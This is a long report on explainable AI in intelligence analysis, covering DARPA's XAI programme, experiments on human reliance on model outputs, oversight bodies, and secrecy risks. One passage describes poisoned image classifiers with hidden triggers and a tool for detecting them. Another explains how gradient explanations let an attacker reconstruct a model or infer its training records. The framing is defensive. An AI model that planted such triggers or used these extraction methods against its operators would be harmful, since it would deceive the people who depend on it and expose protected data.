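The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing for the US National Academies by Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019. Researchers guided about 1,900 of the participants in person or by video. The other 10,800 did the experiments alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

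That is a lot of testing for a field in which, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, researchers often do not test their explanation methods on people. But the total combines many separate studies with different tasks and software, so it does not show how many people were tested for any one finding.

The Naval Research Laboratory had less control over these studies than DARPA first intended. In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments, using a framework that the laboratory had prepared. In the second, the laboratory was supposed to set common problems and test conventional systems on them for comparison. DARPA dropped the common problems because it came to value variety more. The laboratory instead scored the design of each study, including its participants, hypotheses, data collection and analysis. The scoring probably prevented some badly designed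 experiments, but the teams were still testing their own software. Without a shared task, there is also no direct way to tell whether Raytheon's four kinds of explanation worked better than Rutgers's training examples.

### Preference, trust and performance

The clearest finding was that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions without explanations. The *HIVE* study of heat maps found the same preference.

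A second finding, from the Berkeley team, was that letting people give a self-driving car advice as written rules increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. DARPA wanted users to trust a system only as far as it deserved. The advice also made the car safer, so some of the extra trust was probably justified.

Turek reported three conditions that affect whether explanations improve performance:

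- The task has to be hard enough for an explanation to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are particularly valuable for unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.

Oregon State University's team encountered the third condition in its work on strategy games, in which participants assessed an AI player. The participants had to form a mental model of the player and also invent a method for doing so, which exhausted them. The researchers then gave some of them a structured procedure based on the after-action review, the debriefing soldiers hold after a mission. Those participants found significantly more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning, and significantly fewer of the flaws they reported were false.

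Some of these conditions favour explanations for the quarry analyst and others do not. Explanations should help her because launchers are hard to tell from cranes and only about 8 percent of the detector's boxes on the border are right. But she has sixty images to review in a night, and a heat map for each one adds work.

There is also reason to doubt the second condition. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that written explanations from a language model made people slightly more likely to accept its wrong answers. Turek gives no figures for the size of the effects he lists, and the evaluation report he cites beside them dates from May 2019, when the programme had completed only one of its three evaluations. He also warns that measurements can change over time, so a result from one short session may not hold for an analyst who uses the same tool for a year.

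Some studies measured users' understanding of an algorithm instead of their performance. Researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare showed radiologists an algorithm's answer on whether a patient had a collapsed lung, along with example images chosen to explain it. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. Predicting the answer does not by itself improve a diagnosis, but it could help a doctor recognise the kind of image on which the algorithm fails.

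### Better models and poisoned ones

DARPA began the programme expecting accurate models to be hard to explain. It illustrated this with a "notional" graph, not plotted from measurements, that showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. By 2021 the programme's managers had seen cases in which work on explanation made a model more accurate.

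Their example was Guided Zoom, whose inventors include Petsiuk and Saenko, the developers of the *RISE* heat maps. The software compares the evidence behind a classifier's first answer with the evidence it used in training, and can then correct the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on types of aircraft. These are the only accuracy figures in Turek's briefing, and they measure the accuracy of models, not of the people who use them. Guided Zoom might not have caught the quarry error. If the detector had also relied on pads in training, the pad would have looked like the right evidence.

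A project with IARPA studied poisoned classifiers, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI programme. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it makes mistakes whenever a certain trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the image. A tool from Carnegie Mellon University let people search for possible triggers and test them. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The researchers also found that anyone who finds something close to the trigger can exploit a poisoned model. They recommended that software screen the models and that people make the final decision.

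### What did not work

DARPA asked the psychologists for a computational model that could predict how well a given explanation would work. This would have let developers compare explanations without recruiting new participants each time. The programme's managers acknowledged in 2021 that the goal was too ambitious. The psychologists instead produced descriptive models, which helped researchers design studies but could not replace the studies.

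The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and the managers thought software that could adapt its explanations in this way was well beyond the state of the art. They wrote that the field still needed well-established measures of explanation that developers could easily use, and that researchers tended to stay within one discipline, although the best studies had come from teams that combined several.

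### The toolkit and the next programmes

DARPA collected the programme's code, papers and reports in the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which anyone can search and use for free under its contributors' licences. DARPA designed the programme for end users such as analysts, but the best-documented use of its software is in the Pentagon's model-testing suite, for which Kitware maintains the saliency tools.

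DARPA has also returned to systems that reason with rules. Its CLARA programme, which took proposals until April 17, 2026, combines these systems with machine learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists military planning, medical decisions and supply chains as example applications.

The explainable AI programme's most direct successor is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation created in response to America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. The plan called for a programme led by DARPA "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The two agencies worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office for AI testing and standards. Eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen Pentagon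 and intelligence agencies helped choose AI Forge's research problems at a workshop in January 2026.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets five challenges for interpretability research:

- Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress.
- Trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
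- Generate explanations automatically for different users, and keep checking that they are true.
- Explain why an AI agent, a system that plans and uses software tools by itself, took a particular series of actions.
- Evaluate AI systems for scientific research that may know more than the experts judging them.

The first challenge reflects a criticism that many existing methods show only that a feature mattered, as when a heat map marks a gravel pad in red. A causal account would also have to predict what the detector would do if snow covered the pad. The second challenge suits agencies that buy models they cannot inspect. The third addresses the danger, not mentioned in the 2016 call, that automated explanation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. None of the five focuses on DARPA's original problem, an analyst deciding which recommendations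 to report.

DARPA plans to give each university-led project $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. The first round of applications had closed by late August 2026, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's online forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The forum had also condensed the interpretability challenges into two: predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them.

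## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

DARPA's programme found that people like systems that explain their outputs, but gave no overall figure for how much explanations improve decisions. To measure the improvement, researchers need to know how often people accept a model's output when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. In many experiments, explanations raise both rates. Whether decisions improve then depends largely on how often the model is right.

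### The arithmetic of reliance

For a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a box contains a launcher, the accuracy of people working with a model is

accuracy = p·a + (1−p)·(1−b)

Here p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of its right outputs that people accept, and b is the share of its wrong outputs that they accept. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right one. Overreliance means a high b, and appropriate reliance means a high a and a low b.

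Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time, and an agency adds explanations to its outputs.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that analysts accept (a) | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs that analysts accept (b) | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs caught, per 1,000 cases | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy of analysts with the model | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 85% | 85% |

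The analysts became more accurate with explanations because they overrode the model less often, and the model was usually right. But they caught half as many of its errors as before, and they were still slightly less accurate than the model alone. Reporting only their accuracy would make the explanations look like a success.

The same change in behaviour lowers accuracy when the model is right less than two-thirds of the time. If it is right half the time, accuracy falls from 62.5 to 57.5 percent. On the border, where about 8 percent of the quarry detector's boxes are right, accuracy would fall from 44 to 26 percent. Analysts who see that many false alarms would probably become more suspicious, so a and b would not stay fixed. Still, the calculation shows why a result from an accurate model cannot be applied to a rare target.

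Analysts are more accurate than the model alone only if they reject more wrong outputs than right ones. If the model is right 85 percent of the time, an analyst who rejects 5 percent of its right outputs has to reject more than 28 percent of its wrong ones to improve on its accuracy.

### Explanations against a plain confidence score

Many early experiments used models that were much more accurate than their users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which people judging the nutrition of food were right 46 percent of the time alone and 74 percent with the model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. As in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the model would have looked helpful.

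Bansal and colleagues picked examples on which the model was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 online workers, screened them, and kept about 100 for each version of each task. In two tasks, workers judged whether a beer or book review was positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the exam questions. Workers earned a bonus for scores above 90 percent on the reviews, which they could not reach by always agreeing with the model.

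One group saw the model's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw highlighted words or short written arguments, either for the model's answer alone or for its two likeliest answers. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 percent, those who saw the confidence score got 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of the model's answer got 88 percent. On all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them.

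Although the averages were flat, a and b had both risen. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, and less accurate on the beer reviews and exam questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 points when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and seeing such obvious mistakes may have taught them to be wary.

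Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the argument for a second answer only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the doubtful answers, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer improves accuracy only if the person can then work out the right one. Explanations of the reviews written by a person instead of software did not significantly improve accuracy either, although 70 percent of the workers who saw them on the beer task found the model's assistance useful, against 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score.

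In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested if-then rules as explanations on 300 online workers. Each rule listed details about a person that were enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the person's other details were. Half of the workers judged whether a person earned a high income, and the other half judged whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. Two of the five researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

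On the income task, where the model was right about 84 percent of the time, its predictions made people significantly more accurate, and adding the rule did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the reoffending task, where the model was right about 69 percent of the time, neither the predictions nor the rules made a significant difference. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the model's help did better than the model. Ten had seen predictions alone and four had also seen explanations, which is too few to compare the groups.

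With 50 people in each group, the experiment could detect a medium-sized benefit but might have missed a small one. On the income task, people with explanations clearly did better than people with no help. Without the group that saw only predictions, the researchers would have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the model's predictions.

### More than 100 experiments together

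Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

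In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). In the second comparison, the 142 results from systems with explanations averaged −0.25 and the 228 from systems without them averaged −0.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into choosing the right tasks and dividing the work between people and AI.

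Explanations may still help in some settings and harm in others, because opposite effects would cancel out in the average. Results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether explanations work for some kinds of model and not for others.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same kind of interface for several tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling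 when to overrule the AI.

That is encouraging for an imagery analyst with one enlarged picture and years of experience, who is probably better than the detector. It is less encouraging for an analyst judging whether two records match, because the software may weigh the frequency of a surname better than she does. Agencies also cannot simply choose whichever performs better, the analyst or the software, because ICD 505 requires a person to answer for the analysis. In many cases the relevant comparison is therefore between analysts with the tool and analysts without it, and that comparison favours AI.

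Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work. In one, the model estimated whether it or a person was more likely to be right about each image, and gave people the images it predicted it would get wrong. Together they scored 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the model alone. A detector could divide the border images in the same way if its confidence scores for them were reliable.

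Later experiments mostly confirm that explanations change agreement more than accuracy. Benk and Miller's 2026 study, described earlier, found about the same accuracy with and without explanations but a lower threshold for saying yes. The formula applies exactly to the 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, because its questions had yes-or-no answers. Written explanations raised a by 11 points and b by about 5, so if readers kept the same habits, the explanations would improve accuracy with any model that is right more than about 30 percent of the time. This is a better result than in the invented example, though readers still did worse than the model.

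### When checking is easier than doing the work

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, more or less consciously, between doing a task themselves, checking the AI's answer and accepting it. People weigh the effort of each option against how much they value a right answer. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many accept the answer without reading the explanation.

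In one study, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people were. In some versions it also highlighted its path to that exit, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. When the same path appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. Higher pay also reduced overreliance. In the version that made errors most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

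A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a complete path proves that the exit is right and a path through a wall proves that it isn't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. That would explain many of the disappointing results, including those with heat maps and highlighted text.

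Some intelligence outputs are similar to the maze in that an analyst can check them. The analyst can open the passage that a summary cites, listen to the moment in a recording where the software detected "tubes", or look up the phone record behind each step of a path between two people. A heat map over the quarry doesn't let the analyst check whether the detection is right.

Fok also separates two standards for appropriate reliance on a model. Under the outcome standard, accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Under the strategy standard, reliance is appropriate if it was sensible given what the person could have known. An analyst who accepts a detection that has passed every available check has followed a good strategy, even if the vehicle later turns out to be a crane. The formula with a and b measures only outcomes.

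### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they can agree. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such measures, which they call cognitive forcing, including making people wait for the AI's explanation or give their own decision first. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. According to Miller, cognitive forcing slightly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not significantly improve overall performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that this was because people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

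Forcing lowers both a and b in the formula, whereas persuasive explanations raise them. Suppose forcing lowered a from 0.95 to 0.90 and b from 0.80 to 0.65 for the analysts in the invented example. Their accuracy would fall from about 84 to 82 percent with a model that is right 85 percent of the time, but rise from 57.5 to 62.5 percent with one that is right half the time. An agency therefore has more reason to make analysts commit first where false alarms are common, as they are with launchers on an empty border, than where the model is nearly always right.

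Forcing also takes time, and people dislike it even when it helps them. An analyst with sixty images to review in a night could write her own judgment first for just the few that might lead to a report.

### Fraud analysts at work

Like people doing triage in an intelligence agency, professional fraud analysts look for something uncommon that other people are trying to hide, and they have little time for each case. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, studied three fraud analysts, the entire available staff, using real purchases from an online retailer. A model gave each purchase a risk score. The retailer's system automatically approved purchases with low scores and rejected those with high scores. The analysts reviewed most of the rest, about 15 percent of which were fraudulent,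 and could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

The researchers assigned 500 purchases to each of seven versions of the task. Three versions added the six factors that counted most in the score, according to LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. The last two methods are designed for models built from decision trees. Two more versions showed sham explanations, which used random factors or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, because some mistakes cost more than others. The researchers estimated that missing a fraud cost nearly four times as much as wrongly blocking a purchase of the same value.

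| What the analysts saw besides the purchase data | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Correct decisions | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random factors | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
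| Score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

Counting ten minutes for every purchase they escalated, analysts were significantly faster with the risk score. Explanations slowed them down again, significantly so for the two tree methods, without significantly improving their decisions, and sham explanations did about as well as real ones. The ranking of LIME depends on the measure used. Analysts who saw it made the most correct decisions but lost the most revenue, although neither difference from the score alone was significant.

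Explanations made the analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME. Their confidence dropped with the sham explanations, so they could tell good explanations from nonsense, but their decisions did not reflect this.

The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there was no effect. Each version contained only about 75 frauds, and confirming a drop in the share caught from 49 to 39 percent would take more than 300 in each. The analysts also saw the versions in a fixed order, with the plain data first and the sham explanations last, so practice may have affected the results. They reviewed the purchases on which the model's predictions were least certain, where explanations might be least useful.

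An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and retailer and nearly the same task, found evidence that explanations help, while the later one found none. Its analysts were less accurate with the score than without it, and adding explanations recovered much of the loss. Half of the purchases in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, and it counted every error equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to design choices like these.

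In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they had stopped using explanations that did not make sense, and another checked each one against the data, which took time. The analysts wanted to compare an explanation with their team's usual practice and see how accurate it had been on earlier purchases. Both requests are for help with checking, in line with Fok's argument.

### Trust among intelligence staff

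Studies closer to intelligence work have mostly measured trust. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) turns the nine tradecraft standards of ICD 203 into a checklist for rating AI systems. To validate it, Salehi and colleagues (2023) built two tools, one for checking identities at a security post and one for summarising text. They made two versions of each, one designed to score well on the checklist and one designed to score badly. The 177 subject-matter experts who tried the tools generally gave higher ratings to the versions designed to score well, and the ratings correlated strongly with the experts' trust in the tools. The researchers caution that a higher rating may not mean better decisions.

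The scorecard measures something analysts recognise as good practice, and it would be useful for writing specifications. But a tool could win trust by documenting its sources neatly while a and b both rose. To validate the scorecard as a guide to decisions, researchers would need to test a version of the tool with known errors in its outputs and count how often the experts noticed them.

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked intelligence staff about incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. Explainability and performance came up most often, and most incidents involved more than one factor. Trust also depended on other people, such as the tool's developers and colleagues who used its outputs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022) also covers what analysts need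 in order to trust machine learning. Such interviews can explain why staff stop using a tool, but they can't show whether stopping was the right decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output because it comes from a machine, and to stop looking for other information. It can lead an analyst to accept a box drawn in error, or to assume that an image without a box contains nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from a machine when one would accept the same advice from a person.

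Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied aversion to AI advice and automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. If the pattern holds for analysts, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting of AI than no course. However, the participants were members of the public, and their knowledge of AI did not come from training in the study.

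### What the experiments leave open about analysts

Most of this evidence comes from participants who were not experts, but expertise alone does not seem to protect people. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average result was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. These experiments differ from intelligence work more in their tasks than in their participants' expertise.

Participants took about 17 seconds to judge each review and had to give an answer. An intelligence analyst can leave a question open for a day, ask for a radar image or telephone a colleague. An explanation that fails to improve a quick decision might still help her choose among these options, but none of these experiments would have recorded that benefit. The experiment with fraud analysts came closest to measuring it because they could pass a case on, but explanations did not significantly change how often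 they did so.

Participants in the Bansal and Alufaisan experiments learned after every answer whether they had been right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, so they have less chance to learn when a model fails or to stop reading explanations that don't help. The fraud analysts, who got no feedback in their experiment, told the researchers that they had missed it and that regular feedback was an important part of their normal work. For intelligence work, however, experiments without feedback are more realistic.

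Researchers need to know the right answers to score participants' decisions, so they tend to choose clear cases. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews for this reason. Intelligence questions are often ambiguous even in hindsight, and some, such as whether an army meant to attack, have no answer that anyone can look up.

An agency could run a better experiment on its own staff by mixing old cases whose truth later emerged, such as the crane at the quarry, into the normal workload and withdrawing them before anyone reported them. Finding enough errors would be difficult. Researchers need about 80 decisions on wrong outputs with explanations and 80 without to detect a change in b from 60 to 80 percent. If the model is right 85 percent of the time, an ordinary sample of its outputs would need more than 500 cases in each group. Deliberately choosing wrong outputs reduces that number,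 but analysts who notice the model failing more than usual will start to distrust it, and the experiment will measure that distrust as well.

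## What customers and overseers are told, and what secrecy withholds

Nearly all of those experiments tested people who could see a model's output for themselves. Customers and overseers usually depend on what the agency tells them about it, and some of the information they need would also help an army hide its launchers.

### What a customer can use

A customer needs to know how far to trust the output, what the judgment is based on and what would change it. For the quarry, the agency could have told the commander this in a few sentences, without explaining neural networks. A computer-vision model flagged the vehicle, and only about one in twelve of its flags on this border is right. The analyst who confirmed the flag used the same photograph, and no other sensor has examined the site. If an independent radar also flagged the vehicle, the probability of a launcher would rise to nearly two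 in three. A picture showing a crane hook would overturn the judgment.

CETaS studied what senior British officials ask for by gathering views from 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and by running an exercise with 16 senior officials in January 2024. The exercise used an election security scenario with invented outputs from a technically plausible classifier. All the officials were uncomfortable with models nobody could interpret and wanted corroboration from evidence they could understand. They generally trusted AI more to spot an event than to establish its cause, and thought it could prompt an investigation but could not justify high-stakes action alone. Only a minority asked how the system had performed before or how its developers had trained it.

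The exercise covered one scenario, the officials knew researchers were watching, and nobody measured whether the officials decided well. It is therefore evidence only of what customers want. But the officials were right to ask for corroboration, as the radar example shows.

For the written product, CETaS proposes that analysts reduce technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. They would then merge these two into a single rating of "statistical confidence" to help them choose a likelihood term. This keeps the product readable, but the rating describes the model, not the individual detection. The quarry detector could earn a high rating for its low false-alarm rate and steady record, although eleven of its twelve flags on the border are wrong. The analyst would have to allow for the base rate separately,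 and the commander could not tell whether she had.

Participants generally agreed that most products need only mention that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for accounting for the AI's limits. One interviewee worried that detail about a tool might lead officials to give it more weight than other sources. CETaS therefore recommends a plain main text, with technical detail on request and short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings. Detail on request mainly helps officials who know what to ask for, and in the exercise those with technical knowledge led the discussion while the others dropped out of parts of it. A base rate as low as the quarry detector's therefore belongs in the main text.

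### What an overseer can use

An overseer asks whether the agency used the model lawfully, whether it had tested the model, and whether it could correct a mistake. The overseer can answer most of these questions from records, provided they also show the legal authority for collecting the data and every report that relied on the model's output.

Records are not enough to establish whether a model relied on something forbidden. Suppose software ranks travellers for closer examination and the law prohibits selecting them by religion. The log may show that religion was not among the inputs, even though the model inferred it from birthplace and first name. To check for this, the overseer would have to change those details and see whether the ranking changed. That requires the same model version, somebody who can run it and permission to do so.

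Overseers have only recently begun to examine agencies' AI. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) approves and inspects the use of covert powers by about 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies. During 2024 it defined which AI systems fall within its remit, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). These systems include tools that support applications for covert powers, analyse the data obtained or manage its retention and sharing, even if the AI is part of ordinary commercial software. Inspectors now use this definition to identify relevant cases, and are particularly concerned with whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion into people's lives. The report's chapter on technology contains no findings about a particular system.

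IPCO has a panel of six technical experts, some of whom joined inspections at MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ in 2024. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether so small a group can match the agencies. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is about 4 percent lower than the year before, and the Commissioner has warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. ISC (2025), a press notice from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, refers to the "long-standing inadequacy" of the committee's own governance, resourcing and remit.

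The Dutch overseer, the CTIVD, has direct access to the systems of the country's two intelligence services. Their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can hire outside experts. In September 2025, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it announced an exploratory inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated data analysis. The inquiry aims to map these uses and estimate the risks to citizens' rights. The CTIVD would assess legality only in a possible follow-up. Its supervisors do not judge whether the services' work is effective, which is a matter for ministers, parliament and the national audit office. A detector that was usually wrong could therefore pass review, unless its errors made the intrusion disproportionate.

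The CTIVD's published findings so far mostly concern the data that such models use. In 2026 it reported on bulk datasets, large collections of data mostly about people whom the services are not investigating. It found that too many people had access, that the services kept data too long, and that they used it for purposes the rules did not allow, according to *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The ministers accepted most of the recommendations in whole or in part in their reply, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. These faults matter for models too, because a model trained on records that should have been deleted may keep what it learned from them after the deletion.

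Canada's review agency, NSIRA, opened a review of AI across national security and intelligence work on October 27, 2025. The letter announcing the review, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), cites a legal right to full and timely access to information. According to meadowlakeNOW, the letter went to bodies such as the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. A year earlier, a federal advisory group had asked the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their current and planned uses of AI, according to Lethbridge News Now's *National security agencies should detail how they're using AI* (2024).

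In the United States, published inspector general findings about particular intelligence models are hard to locate, so the Government Accountability Office's review of Pentagon projects is one of the nearest equivalents.

### What an explanation gives away

Many explanations reveal a source because they refer to the input. If the agency told the sender of the message about the tubes which words had raised the score, the sender would learn that the agency reads messages on that network. A heat map printed over a satellite image shows how sharp the satellite's pictures are. A chart that credits a match to a passport number indicates that the agency holds the airline's records. Blurring the image or deleting the words protects the source but removes the evidence the reader was supposed to check.

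An explanation can also reveal a threshold. Suppose the mobilisation model counts bridging trucks and issues a warning at 40 if the other signs stay the same. The opposing army might discover this by moving trucks and watching whether the border troops go on alert. If it knew only that the threshold was between 1 and 100, it would need up to seven attempts, halving the range each time, and each attempt would take time and might cause alarm. A leaked counterfactual explanation stating that 39 trucks would not have triggered a warning would reveal the threshold at once.

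A gradient explanation can disclose the whole model. Milli and colleagues showed this in 2019, starting with a linear model of d inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

In a linear model with d features, the gradient for input x_i is the weight w_i, so one explanation lists every weight, and the score that comes with it gives the intercept b. Somebody who saw only scores would need d + 1 of them, for suitably different inputs, to work out the same numbers. For a linear model with SKYNET's 80 features, that would be 81 scores instead of one explanation.

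The mobilisation model is almost as easy to copy. With all three signs present, it gives a probability p of 0.786. The gradients are 0.252 for the trucks, 0.337 for the hospital and 0.168 for the leave order. In this kind of model, each gradient is the weight multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.168 here. Dividing by 0.168 gives weights of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and the offset of −3.2 can then be calculated from the probability. An opponent who saw this one explanation could calculate the warning for any combination of signs.

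Neural networks take more work to copy, because their gradients change from one input to another. Milli and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold. As an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. The attacker can work out that unit's weights from the jump, except for their sign, which takes a further step. The number of explanations an attacker needs depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of inputs. The researchers also copied networks trained on small images, using far fewer queries with gradients than with predictions alone.

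The quarry detector has many more layers, and an opposing army cannot normally submit images to it. One heat map in a leaked report would reveal very little about the detector's tens of millions of weights. The danger is greater if an agency gives allies or contractors a tool that explains every output, because an intruder could collect thousands of explanations through one compromised account. Readable models are the most exposed, because a spy can memorise a point score with three numbers and a threshold just as an analyst can.

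Explanations can also leak training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether an outsider could use them to tell if a particular record was in the training set. Networks are often more confident on examples they trained on, and small changes to those inputs have little effect on the output, so the values in a gradient explanation vary less. The researchers used this variation to guess which records were training examples, and did clearly better than chance on some datasets. Explanations that worked by altering the input leaked less in their tests. Those that showed users the most influential training records leaked most, because they disclosed the records themselves, and repeated queries could recover much of a training set.

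A leaked explanation from a model like SKYNET could tell a courier that the agency already knew his phone. Explanations that show similar past cases would be especially risky to share, because a prototype network may reveal a secret photograph when it shows the launch tube it has matched.

ODNI addresses this problem in ICD 505 through classification, the marking that determines who may read a document. Each agency must decide whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate the classified data it was exposed to. If it could, its outputs normally take the highest classification and strictest handling rules found in that data, although staff may mark an output differently if existing guidance supports this. A detector trained partly on top secret images could therefore produce boxes, and presumably explanations, that the commander's staff are not allowed to read. An agency can avoid this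 by training a second detector on images with a lower classification, but it must test that detector separately. The model must also run on systems approved for "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals".

### Telling each reader less

Agencies deal with the conflict between explanation and secrecy by giving some readers more detail than others. They can write a report in layers, with the full evidence at the highest classification and shorter versions at lower ones. CETaS recommends layers that differ in technical difficulty, which do not always match the layers of classification. A minister with access to every secret may understand little about error rates, while a supplier's engineer who understands the model may not be allowed to see the images it processes.

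A summary for wider circulation usually removes the source. It might attribute the quarry detection to "a reliable technical source" and the radar flag to another. The commander would assume they were independent and put the probability at 64 percent. If the same metal boom could have triggered both sensors, the probability would be about 26 percent. The agency could prevent this error without naming either sensor by stating that the two sources tend to make the same mistakes.

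Another approach is to show cleared reviewers everything and the public only their conclusions. Some Dutch reports have a secret annex, and one in 2025 went only to a parliamentary committee. British agencies may hold datasets containing health records under a special warrant. IPCO cannot publish whether any agency did so in 2024, but it reports finding no breach of the safeguards. Readers have to trust the reviewers, who depend on being given access. In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents only in September 2024.

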